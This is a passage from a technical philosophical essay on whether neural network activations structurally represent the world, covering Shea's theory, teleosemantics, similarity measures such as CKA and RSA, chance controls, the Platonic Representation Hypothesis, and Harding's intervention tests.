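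Philosophers disagree about how much representation requires beyond a matching structure. Shea reads Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004) as holding that the match itself can be the basis of content, although Williams notes that they also appeal to interpretation. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) require the system to exploit the match. Williams quotes Lee and Calder's (2023) summary of what most authors now accept: the system has a task, the outcome depends on a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is.

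### Shea's account

Shea turns this idea into a definition. A structural correspondence between a relation R on vehicles and a relation S in the world is *exploitable* by a system if it meets two conditions:

1. Processing in the system is systematically sensitive to R.
2. S, and the things it relates, are significant to the system, given its tasks.

Williams calls these *causal sensitivity* and *success relevance*. Williams treats the second as a matter of degree, asking whether the system does better at its task as the correspondence gets closer, which is easier to test than significance.

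Williams retells an example from Shea's earlier work in which a matching structure fails on causal sensitivity. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour, and their hues happen to match something in a person's surroundings. Hue is natural enough, but no process in the brain responds to differences in hue, so the hues represent nothing. Williams adds a case that fails on success relevance. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its activity patterns, the asteroids don't affect whether the frog catches flies.

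"Systematically" in the definition means that the same relation between different pairs of vehicles should have the same effect, and that if the relation comes in degrees, the effect should vary with them. Suppose a model calculates the distance between two of the four towns by halving the difference between their first coordinates. A difference of 2 then gives 1 km, whether the towns are A and B or B and C.

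The same model illustrates success relevance. With the coordinates 1, 3, 5 and 9, it gets all six distances right. If D's coordinate is changed to 7, the model places D a kilometre too near and gets three of the six wrong. The same procedure gets none right when it runs on the second coordinate (7, 2, 9, 4), even though Newman's construction gives that coordinate a perfect match with the order of the road. A model that stored the six distances in a table would get them all right whatever the coordinates were, so it would not be exploiting the coordinates.

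A system can have an exploitable correspondence without using it. Shea therefore holds that the vehicles have content only if the correspondence explains how the system performs its task, through an algorithm that uses R. The explanation must also be *unmediated*, which rules out cases where S merely happens to match some other structure that explains the performance. When a correspondence meets these conditions, the fact that R holds between two vehicles represents that S holds between the corresponding things.

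### The rat's map

Shea's main example is the system of place cells in the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. A place cell is a neuron that fires mainly when the rat is in one location. Recordings of 32 such cells in a square arena show one firing in the top right corner, another halfway down the left side, and so on.

These cells alone don't make a map, because a rat could learn to pull a lever whenever the cell for the top-right location fires without using any relation between cells. As the rat explores, cells for nearby places come to activate one another, and this co-activation matches how near the places are to each other. The cells' physical layout doesn't match it, because neighbouring cells in the hippocampus don't stand for neighbouring places.

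When the rat rests, the cells fire in sequences that its current location does not drive. Some sequences repeat routes it has taken, and others trace a route it is about to take, often towards food. Shea supposes, as a simplification, that the cells go through several sequences that end at the food and the rat then takes the shortest route, though in most models the search happens in parallel across all the cells.

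If that is roughly how rats plan, both conditions hold. The choice of route depends on which cells activate which others, and physical closeness matters to a rat that needs a short way to its food. Co-activation of two cells then represents that two places are near each other. The evidence for this planning mechanism is good but indirect, so the example works better as an illustration of exploitation than as evidence that rats do it in exactly this way.

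Other animals have obvious matches that they do not use. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We can order the calls to match how high off the ground each predator usually is, but a monkey that hears a call does not compare it with the other two. It relies only on the correlation between that call and its predator. In the primary visual cortex, neurons lie in the same arrangement as the parts of the retina they respond to. Researchers debate whether later processing is sensitive to where these neurons lie. Maley cites Artiga's suggestion that the layout may simply save energy as the brain develops.

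Sensitivity to a relation doesn't guarantee structural representation either. When both eyes fix on an object, the difference between their angles indicates how far away it is. Suppose one brain signal represents the left eye's angle, another represents the right eye's, and the brain uses the difference between the two signals to guide a reach. That difference represents the object's distance, not a relation between the eyes, so Shea does not count it as a structural representation. Cases like this are likely to be common in neural networks, where every layer combines numbers from the previous one.

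### What rival accounts explain better

A structural account explains little about what a single alarm call means. Informational accounts do better because they don't require a relation between vehicles. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives Fred Dretske's definition, on which a state carries the information that p if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of p given the state is 1. Other authors require only that the state make p more likely. Shea uses this weaker kind of information to explain which place each place cell stands for, and uses structure only for the relation between cells.

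Like the toy theory about the wall under a red lamp, informational accounts can leave no room for error. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs 100 times, 95 times because of a dog and 5 times because of a horse in poor light. The probability of a dog given the state is 0.95, and the probability of a dog or a horse is 1. On the strict definition, the state carries the information "dog or horse", not "dog". Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would admit "dog", but "dog or horse" would still pass. Landau and Keren add that the state also varies with each step between the dog and the brain, such as the pattern of light on the retina.

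A structural account doesn't escape this problem by itself. Maley reports an argument by Nirshberg and Shapiro that any structure is homomorphic to many others. Shea uses the system's tasks to narrow down the options. This idea comes from *teleosemantics*, the family of theories on which content depends on function. Ruth Millikan developed a classic version in 1984. On these theories, a state represents dogs if its function is to respond to dogs, so it is an error when a horse triggers it.

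We find a system's function by looking at its history. A frog will snap at any small, dark flying thing. Frogs kept this habit because such things have usually been flies, so Williams, following Shea, takes the frog's task to be catching flies, or nutritious things. A frog that swallows a pellet has therefore failed, even though it did what it was disposed to do. Shea accepts several kinds of history, including natural selection, contribution to a system's survival, and learning from feedback, which covers training a network. Williams discusses at length what task training gives a language model.

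### Swampman

If content depends on history, a system without a history has no content. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. This duplicate, called Swampman, would talk and act like that person, but no selection or learning would have shaped its states. Many people find it absurd that these states would represent nothing. The machine learning equivalent would be a network whose randomly chosen weights happened to equal those of TaxiGPT.

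Shea accepts that simple systems of this kind would at first have no content, and defends this with another thought experiment. Catcher is a swamp system that reliably catches moving objects. Misser is almost identical, but reliably reaches slightly to one side, so objects glance off its hand. If a chance alteration turns Catcher into Misser and it drops a ball, it is unclear whether it has failed to catch the ball or succeeded at missing it. If only present dispositions matter, whatever a system reliably does counts as success, so dropping the ball does too. Shea concludes that without a history there is no success or failure for content to explain.

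Shea also notes that a swamp system would soon acquire tasks, and with them content, if it started learning from feedback. His theory covers only states simpler than beliefs and conscious thoughts, so it doesn't imply that Swampman has no thoughts.

This answer seems good for simple systems. It is less satisfying for the random twin of TaxiGPT, which would plan routes as well as the original and give the same results on every test of its activations, including interventions. So someone who accepts Shea's account cannot establish content by examining activations alone, and must also know how the network came to be.

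Christopher Peacocke raised a different worry, that teleosemantics ties truth too closely to benefit. An animal might represent a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and survive more often because it runs faster. If content depends on what made the behaviour successful, the animal's state seems to mean "30 feet" and so is not an error. Shea replies that the state could mean "20 feet" only if the animal also used it for something else that fixed that content, such as throwing a stone 20 feet. The simple systems the theory covers, Shea argues, have no such second use. Shea still allows that a state with only one use can often be wrong. For example, an animal that flees from every rustle is usually wrong that a predator is there, even though evolution may have favoured fleeing every time.

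Structural accounts are most useful when a system figures something out without current input, as the resting rat does. They can also explain content that does not come from correlation. An unlabelled dot on a map stands for a place because of its distances from the other dots. Shea suggests that a new place cell that never responded to any location could come to stand for one through its connections to other place cells. But Morgan argues that structural representations are not really distinct from simple detectors, and that even plants contain structural representations. On that view, whatever is special about planning comes from using a model offline, not from its structure alone.

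### Maley and Mallory on analogue representation

In 2026 Maley and Mallory debated whether structural representation is a distinct kind. Maley argues that it is just analogue representation, in which a magnitude in the vehicle rises and falls with a magnitude in the target. Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* contrasts two thermometers. A column of liquid at 74 cm is taller than one at 73 cm, whereas the digits "74" are only different from the digits "73". A greyscale photograph extends the idea to more dimensions, because the grey level at each point follows the brightness of the scene and the positions of the points follow positions in the scene. Maps and three-dimensional models work in the same way, so Maley sees no need for a second category.

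For Mallory, an analogue format becomes a structural representation only when some operation exploits the relations between vehicles. Attention heads, which are components of most current language models, can do this by comparing activations for different tokens, multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Mallory argues that older recurrent networks had no such operation, because they compressed all their earlier input into a single activation. On this view, the same arrangement of activations could be a structural representation in one kind of network and merely analogue in the other.

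Shea similarly distinguishes structural representation from what he calls organisation. Honeybees dance to show where nectar is, and similar dances stand for similar directions. But a bee follows one dance without comparing it with others. The dances are organised, which makes small errors less harmful, but they are not structural representations in Shea's sense.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Maley wants to classify representations separately from the computations that act on them, and agrees that a homomorphism does not show that something is a representation. Both sides can therefore accept that use matters. But Mallory's distinction has measurable consequences. Suppose one model uses a single coordinate to compute how far a town is from the start of the road, and another subtracts two coordinates to compute how far apart two towns are. Adding 2 to every town's coordinate would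 change the first model's answers but not the second's, because the differences between coordinates would stay the same. The presence of attention heads doesn't settle which kind of model one has, since a component that can compare activations may not be making this particular comparison.

### Content as an interpreter's gloss

Some philosophers doubt that internal states have content of their own. Frances Egan has argued that in cognitive science the explanation comes from the computation, and that everyday content is a gloss that helps people connect the computation to what they want to understand. Artiga notes that philosophers proposed structural representation partly to answer sceptics about representation, by identifying processes that are hard to explain without appealing to representation. According to Maley, Artiga argues that no plausible definition of structural representation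 achieves this.

Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen defend a related view of scientific models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a model represents whatever its user stipulates, so a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone says so. The encyclopedia's objection is that this stipulation does not let anyone learn about Madagascar from the salt shaker. Callender and Cohen also exempt mental states, which let people stipulate. They need some such exemption, because if all content came from interpreters, the interpreters' own thoughts would need further interpreters. That regress does not arise for neural networks, since the people who interpret them already have thoughts, so the sceptical view is easier to defend for networks than for minds.

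Shea replies that content explains something a purely internal description leaves out. For the model with the four towns, an internal description would be that it subtracts 3 from 9, halves the result and outputs "3". This predicts the answer for B and D, but it does not explain why the answer is right, or why shifting the coordinates makes the answers worse. Explaining that requires mentioning the road. A sceptic can grant all this and say that the road is relevant only because people chose to mark the answers against it.

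The dispute is then about who or what sets the standard of success. Shea says the system's history does. The sceptic has a point about trained networks that would not apply to a rat, because people chose the feedback the networks were trained on. But once training is over, what the feedback rewarded is a fact about the past, which an interpreter cannot change by stipulation.

### Conditions to check

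Anyone who claims that a structure in a model represents a domain needs to check seven things. The sceptic can accept all seven as conditions for a useful interpretation.

1. *The relations.* Fix both relations before comparing them, and define the one among the activations without mentioning the target, or Newman's construction will guarantee a match.
2. *Independence.* Make sure that the relation exists apart from how later layers react to each activation. A table of stored answers does not count.
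3. *Causal sensitivity.* Change the relation between several pairs of activations. The output should change in the same way each time, and by more when the change is larger.
4. *The task.* State what counts as success and which part of the training made it so. The relation in the target has to matter to that task.
5. *Success relevance.* Distort the correspondence a little at a time and see whether performance falls with it.
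6. *Rival targets.* Look for another structure that also matches and that explains the success more directly. For a language model, patterns in text are the obvious candidate.
7. *Error.* Describe a case in which the activation would be wrong about the target, and the mistake in the output that this should cause.

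## Measuring the match and telling it from chance

After choosing two relations, such as closeness between activations and closeness between towns, a researcher measures how well they match and works out what score chance alone would produce. The available methods detect different relations, so the same network can score well on one method and badly on another.

### Linear probes

The probe ŷ = Wh + b estimates a property of the target from an activation h. To fit it, researchers choose the W and b that minimise the squared errors on some training items. They usually report

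R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the true value for item i, ŷᵢ is the probe's estimate and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1. One that always guesses the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than this on new items scores below 0.

A probe can find structure that takes up only a small part of the activation, because it can give everything else a weight of zero. But it reveals little about distances in the activation space as a whole, because W can stretch some directions and shrink others. A probe could produce a good map of France from activations in which Lille and Marseille lie close together. Linear probes also miss curved arrangements. If a model placed the twelve months around a ring, no linear probe could read the month's number from the ring, because December and January are neighbours there but eleven apart as numbers.

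### Comparing distances and neighbours

Other methods compare the relations directly, without fitting anything. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) defines several. Each takes the same n items in two spaces, such as a model's activations and positions on the ground, or the activations of two models.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) computes the distance between every pair of items in each space, then the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The correlation is high when pairs that are closer together in one space also tend to be closer together in the other, regardless of how much closer they are.

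*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is sensitive to the sizes of distances as well as their order. Let X and Y be tables with one row per item and one column per dimension, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a space or enlarging it evenly does not change the score, but stretching it in one direction does. The directions along which the items vary most have the most influence.

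*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* finds the k nearest neighbours of each item in each space, N₁(i) and N₂(i), and averages the share that the two sets have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k.

It detects agreement about which items are close, and misses both exact distances and the arrangement of items that are far apart.

The example of four towns at 0, 1, 2 and 4 km shows how the measures can give different results. The first row of the table uses the coordinate that follows the road, the second row has D moved far away, and the third row uses the jumbled second coordinate.

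| Values for A, B, C, D | Overlap (k = 1) | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 5, 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 7, 2, 9, 4 | 0 | −0.68 | 0.02 |

B is equally close to A and C on the road, and the overlap score assumes the same tie-break in both spaces. Moving D doesn't change any town's nearest neighbour and hardly affects the order of the distances, but it changes their ratios a lot, and only CKA drops much. With a single coordinate and a single position per town, CKA equals the R² of a linear probe fitted to all four towns. A researcher who claims that a model preserves ratios of distance therefore can't rely on neighbour overlap.

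All three measures use the whole activation unless the researcher picks out a part of it. Suppose the activation consists of both coordinates, so that A is (1, 7), B is (3, 2), C is (5, 9) and D is (9, 4). RSA falls from 1 to 0.32, although a linear probe can still recover every position from the first coordinate alone. RSA can therefore be low even when part of the activation contains a perfect map.

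### How easily four towns match by luck

A random coordinate has a 2 in 24, or 1 in 12, chance of putting the four towns in road order, forwards or backwards. Someone who looks through 10 random coordinates has a 1 − (11/12)¹⁰ = 58% chance of finding at least one match. With 50 coordinates, the chance is 99%. Using more towns makes chance matches much rarer. For eight towns, only 2 of 40,320 orders follow the road, so 1,600 random coordinates would produce 0.08 matches on average.

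Probes have even more room for luck. A probe that reads three coordinates has to satisfy one equation for each town:

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + b = y.

Four towns give four equations in four unknowns (w₁, w₂, w₃ and b). If the three coordinates are independent, these equations have a solution for any four values of y. The probe would therefore fit the towns' positions, their populations or four random numbers equally well.

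A probe with d independent dimensions can fit any d + 1 values exactly. If the activations are random, its R² on the n items it was fitted to averages d/(n − 1). For four towns, that is 1/3 with one dimension, 2/3 with two and 1 with three. A probe on a layer of 4,096 units could fit arbitrary labels for 4,097 towns.

Whole networks can also fit arbitrary labels. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, discusses a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks with millions of parameters fitted random labels perfectly. The same kind of network also predicted new cases well when the labels were real. Performance on new items is therefore evidence of structure, but a good fit to the training items is not.

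### Controls

Testing a probe on items it was not fitted to removes most of this luck. If a probe that reads the two coordinates above is fitted only to A, B and C, with their true positions of 0, 1 and 2, it ignores the second coordinate and correctly puts D at 4 km. The result is different if the towns are given false positions, with A at 4, B at 0, C at 2 and D at 1. The probe again fits A, B and C exactly, with weights of −0.75 and 0.5 and an intercept of 1.25, but it puts D at −3.5 instead of 1.

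The researcher has to hold out whole towns from training, not just individual sentences. If each town appears in ten sentences, and some sentences about Lyon are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can memorise where Lyon is. A stricter version holds out a whole region, so that the probe cannot place Versailles using only the similarity between its activation and the one for Paris.

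A *control task* shows how much a probe can memorise. The researcher assigns each town a random position, keeps that position the same in every sentence, and fits the same kind of probe to the random positions. Suppose the probe scores 0.90 on the real positions and 0.85 on the random ones. Most of the 0.90 could then come from memorising names, and the gap between the scores is more informative than either score alone.

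A *permutation test* measures how often luck would do as well as the real data. The researcher shuffles which activation goes with which town, recomputes the score, and repeats this K times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

If the claim is about order, the test needs at least five towns to reach the usual 5% level, because the probability of a perfect match by chance is 2 in 24 (8.3%) with four towns and 2 in 120 (1.7%) with five. The shuffling has to move whole towns rather than individual distances, because the six distances between four towns are not independent. A researcher who picked the best of 48 layers must also pick the best layer for each shuffle, or the test won't account for the luck involved in the search.

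None of this shows that a match came from training, so researchers also need to test a copy of the network with random weights. For example, many towns in Brittany have names that begin with "Plou". Even an untrained network may give these names similar activations because they share letters, and a probe could learn to use that similarity to place the towns in the west of France. Shuffling the towns would not reveal the problem, because the names really are related to location to some extent.

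### Colours, places and dates

Two early studies of language models look different in light of these controls. In one, a 2021 study of colour words, Abdou and colleagues found a modest match. As Williams describes it, they used both RSA and a linear mapping from activations to colours to compare BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space designed so that equal distances correspond to equal perceived differences in colour.

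Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, later repeated the colour comparison with 20 colour words. They avoided the linear mapping because it distorts distances and "easily overfits with only 20 samples". One of their models produced activations of 1,024 numbers, which the arithmetic above shows is enough to fit any 20 colours exactly. RSA has no weights to fit, and 20 colours give 190 distances to compare. The RSA result is therefore the more convincing part of the original study. A picture of activations mapped onto a colour chart is weak evidence unless the mapping also works for colours left out of the fit.

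Huh and colleagues arranged the words in three dimensions to preserve the distances between their activations as well as possible. They then built a second arrangement without a language model, by counting which colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs. Both looked roughly like CIELAB. This makes coincidence a less likely explanation, but it also shows that counting what occurs together is enough to produce the layout.

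In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark studied places and dates in two families of language models, Llama-2 and Pythia. According to Williams, linear probes could decode the locations of landmarks and the times of events from activations at certain layers. Along some directions in the activation space, an event's value also lay between the values of earlier and later events, so the models preserved betweenness. Because the probes were linear, the finding is about a few directions in the activations and does not imply that the closest activations overall belong to the closest places.

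Williams warns that such matches could be coincidences, or could arise because the model tracks some other structure that resembles the geography. Tests with held-out places and shuffled labels can rule out coincidence but not the second explanation, since a different structure with the same shape would also pass these tests.

### Agreement between models

Researchers can also compare models with each other. The idea behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that if networks trained on different data arrive at the same structure, the structure probably belongs to the world that all the data came from.

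Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. They fed the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, computed the neighbour overlap with k = 10 for every pair of layers, and reported the highest score for each pair of models. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with each other.

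The highest agreement between language and vision was about 0.16, out of a maximum of 1. On average, an image and its caption shared 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance alone would give a score of k/(n − 1) = 10/1,023, or about 0.01, which is 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement. They had chosen neighbour overlap partly because CKA showed only a very weak trend, and they argued that the exact similarity between a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates may not matter.

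They also gave a theoretical argument. Some training methods reward a model for telling apart things that occur together from things that do not. In an idealised case, the inner product of the activations for a and b approaches

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the first term is log 4. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. The pictures then occur together with the same probabilities as the captions, so a model of either kind ends up with the same inner products. Real pictures and captions don't pair up like this. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, a caption cannot convey everything about a solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech.

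They linked their realist conclusion to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

### How chance agreement grows with scale

Gröger and colleagues showed that bigger models can appear to match more closely even when they have nothing in common, for two reasons that also applied to the four towns.

The first is width. For two unrelated sets of activations, CKA does not average zero but grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of items. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average over random pairings as

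√(D₁D₂) / (n − 1),

where D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two spaces, meaning roughly how many directions the items spread out along. With 1,024 items and effective dimensions of 100, chance gives a CKA of 0.10. With effective dimensions of 400, it gives 0.39. Neighbour overlap is much less vulnerable, because its chance level of k/(n − 1) does not depend on the size of the model. Gröger and colleagues also passed the same inputs through unrelated random networks, and raw CKA still rose with width.

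The second reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to search. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 scores will be above average even if all of them are due to chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, using the same shuffle at every layer. They recomputed the highest score over all pairs of layers, repeated this hundreds of times, and took as their threshold τ the score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

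max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)),

where s is the raw score. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, and a large one has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.55. Their calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the order reverses.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original study. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability. Unbiased CKA is a version of CKA that already corrects for the number of items.

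| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The growth in global similarity as models improve mostly vanished, but all 204 pairs still agreed more than expected by chance on both kinds of measure. Landau and Keren's summary that many of the reported alignments disappeared is therefore too strong.

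The agreement that remains after calibration is about which items are near each other. Gröger and colleagues tested a version of CKA that depends on exact distances between very close items, and its score fell to about zero after calibration. They proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis instead, which holds that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Video and language models showed the same pattern.

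### How much agreement is left

In a set of 1,024 images, even an image's nearest neighbours can be quite different from it. If the set contains only a few cars, the nearest neighbours of a car will be the other cars in both the vision model and the language model. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set to 15 million images, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10. In a larger set, a car's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose in a vision model, and captions about the same make in a language model. Pairs of vision models or of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

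When Koepke and colleagues instead set k to 1% of the set's size, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the set grew. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange things differently within them. On this reading, what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is also coarse, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between ability and agreement levelled off in recent language models. Poor captions may explain some of this. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models' agreement with a vision model to their scores on a general knowledge test. The correlation was 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions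 to a tenth of their length, so accuracy seems to matter more than detail. Scores on a mathematics test showed no significant correlation with agreement.

Herbst and colleagues also found that the agreement is strongest in later layers, and that about 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions capture most of it. With good captions, the overlap rose above 0.3. That is less than the roughly 0.5 for two models of the same kind but more than CLIP achieved, although its developers trained it specifically to match images with text.

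Defenders of global convergence also have a good reply to Gröger and colleagues. Shi and colleagues point out that the calibration subtracts a threshold set largely by the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the models agree most. If the threshold grows faster than the raw score, calibration can erase a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated scores at a fixed layer, either halfway through the models or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

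This leaves global convergence possible but does little to support it. LLaMA-1 contributed only three model sizes, which can be ranked in just six orders, so a perfect trend would appear by chance at least 1 time in 6. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues had cut off extreme values. Without that step, the trends in another family, BLOOMZ, went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap at the middle layer. Because the trends can change sign with this choice, they are weak evidence either for or against global convergence.

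The vision and language models that Shi and colleagues tested also disagree about which pairs of items are closer together, so the mismatch between them can't be defended as only a difference in how they scale distances. Across 136 pairs of models, allowing any rescaling that preserves the order of the distances explained a median of at most 0.12% of the mismatch beyond what a linear rescaling explained. Shi and colleagues do prove that two training methods can learn the same relation on different scales, but their proof applies to an idealised setting.

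### What agreement leaves undecided

Landau and Keren object that agreement does not settle what a model's states stand for, and their objection would hold even if the agreement were perfect. They accept a modest version of the hypothesis, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data, but not the further step from there to the structure of reality. Comparing two sets of activations cannot distinguish a correct representation from an error or an accidental correlation.

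Suppose two models both give the four towns the values 7, 2, 9 and 4 on a coordinate. The models agree perfectly on every measure, but if that coordinate is supposed to represent the road, both are wrong about it. Models that learned from the same mistaken sources could easily share such errors.

A defender's best reply is that convergence is evidence of a common cause and was never supposed to fix content. A vision model and a language model receive completely different inputs, and separate teams may have trained them. If they still group the same scenes together, something must explain the agreement, and the scenes themselves are an obvious candidate. This argument needs only the coarse agreement that has survived every reanalysis so far, and it leaves a theory such as Shea's to explain what each state means.

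This reply is reasonable for broad categories, such as dogs and cars. It is a weaker argument for realism about finer categories, because the models' training data are not fully independent. People decide what to photograph and how to describe it, so the models could be picking up human habits of classification as well as the structure of the scenes. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers some support for this worry. A text model with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts that accompany 940 million web images, reached an alignment score of 0.184 with vision. The best ordinary language model, with 72 billion parameters, reached 0.154. Training on text that people wrote to go with pictures seems to increase agreement more than scale does.

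To test a claim about towns, comparing a model's activations with an actual map gives better evidence than comparing them with another model's activations, because the map can show that both models are wrong.

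## Testing whether the model uses the structure

If a probe correctly places French towns it was not fitted to, the activations contain a map, but the model does not necessarily use it. An intervention can test whether it does, but a badly designed one can mislead by missing the information the model uses, damaging something else, or producing the expected answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

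### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers widely accept and turns them into tests. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if:

1. *Information:* the activations carry information about the property.
2. *Use:* the system uses this information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation:* an activation can be wrong about the property.

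Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition. The "pattern" is the set of activations h(s) at one layer for all inputs s in the task. A single activation carries no information by itself, because information depends on what the activation would have been for other inputs.

The test for information uses a probe g that gives a probability for each possible value of a property Z. The information that the activations carry about Z is

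I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected loss (the penalty it pays for giving the right value a low probability) can't be lower than H(Z | h). Subtracting the loss from H(Z) therefore gives a minimum for the information. If the four towns on the road are equally common, H(Z) is 2 bits, and a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 1.7 bits about which town it is. Harding counts the criterion as met if some probe's loss on new inputs is below a chosen threshold.

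### Removing the information

To test whether a model uses information in an activation, a researcher removes that information, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse, but each step is harder than it sounds.

Removing the information is hard because nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode it. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the ways they might. An intervention a, which turns an activation h into a(h), has to make every plausible and successful probe less certain:

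H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every such g.

If a probe gives town B a probability of 97% and the other three towns 1% each, its uncertainty is about 0.24 bits. If it gives each town 25% after the edit, its uncertainty is 2 bits. Raising only one probe's uncertainty is not enough, because the later layers might still decode the town in another way, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information. Harding suggests counting only linear probes as plausible, and only the smallest that can decode the information, but regards both restrictions as open to revision. Nobody can check every possible probe, so a researcher has to train several and treat them as a sample.

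Leaving everything else alone means that probes for any other property Y should give about the same probabilities as before:

D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the edit also scrambled which two towns the question was about, a wrong answer would be no evidence that the model uses position. Researchers can't control for every property, but they can control for those that might plausibly explain the output, and choose the smallest edit that works. They can also compare the edit with a random one of the same size, as Elazar and colleagues did in 2020.

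The output must also get worse in the expected way. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If an edit erases whether the subject is singular or plural, these probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it has got worse at the task but still represents the subject as singular.

Lasri and colleagues' 2022 experiment on grammatical number used iterative null space projection, which approximates this test. Researchers train a linear probe, delete the probe's directions from every activation, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property, and that the deletion also damages any other property whose directions overlap with the deleted ones. Overlap is unavoidable in a network like TaxiGPT, which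 encodes more intersections than it has dimensions.

### Correcting an error

Harding's test for misrepresentation moves the activation towards the truth. If p gives the true value of the property a probability of 1, the edit has to satisfy

D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

for every plausible and successful probe, again without disturbing other properties. The activation misrepresented the property if this edit improves the output in the expected way.

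In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, an edit that makes the probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Likewise, if the four-town model places C where B is, correcting C's coordinate should also correct the distances that the model gives for C. If the distances stay wrong, something else is causing the error.

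A popular shortcut is to run the model on one input, such as a sentence with a plural subject, and copy in the activation from another, such as a sentence with a singular subject. Harding objects that this assumes the copied activation is correct. The shortcut can show that changing an activation changes the output, but not that a particular activation was wrong.

### From single activations to relations

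Harding's criteria are about properties of an input, such as which town it names. A model could meet all three criteria for every town without using any of the relations between activations that a structural claim is about.

Suppose someone asks the four-town model how far A is from B. Their coordinates are 1 and 3, and the model answers 1 km. If a researcher raises B's coordinate from 3 to 5, the answer should change to 2 km. That change would show that the model uses B's coordinate, but at least three procedures would produce it. The model might subtract one coordinate from the other and halve the difference. It might calculate B's distance from the start of the road without using A's coordinate, which gives the correct answer here only because A is at the start. Or it might use each coordinate to identify the nearest town and then look up the pair in a table of distances.

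| Coordinates of A and B | Subtracts them | Reads only B's | Looks up the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (no edit) | 1 km | 1 km | 1 km |
| 1 and 5 | 2 km | 2 km | 2 km |
| 6 and 8 | 1 km | 3.5 km | 2 km |

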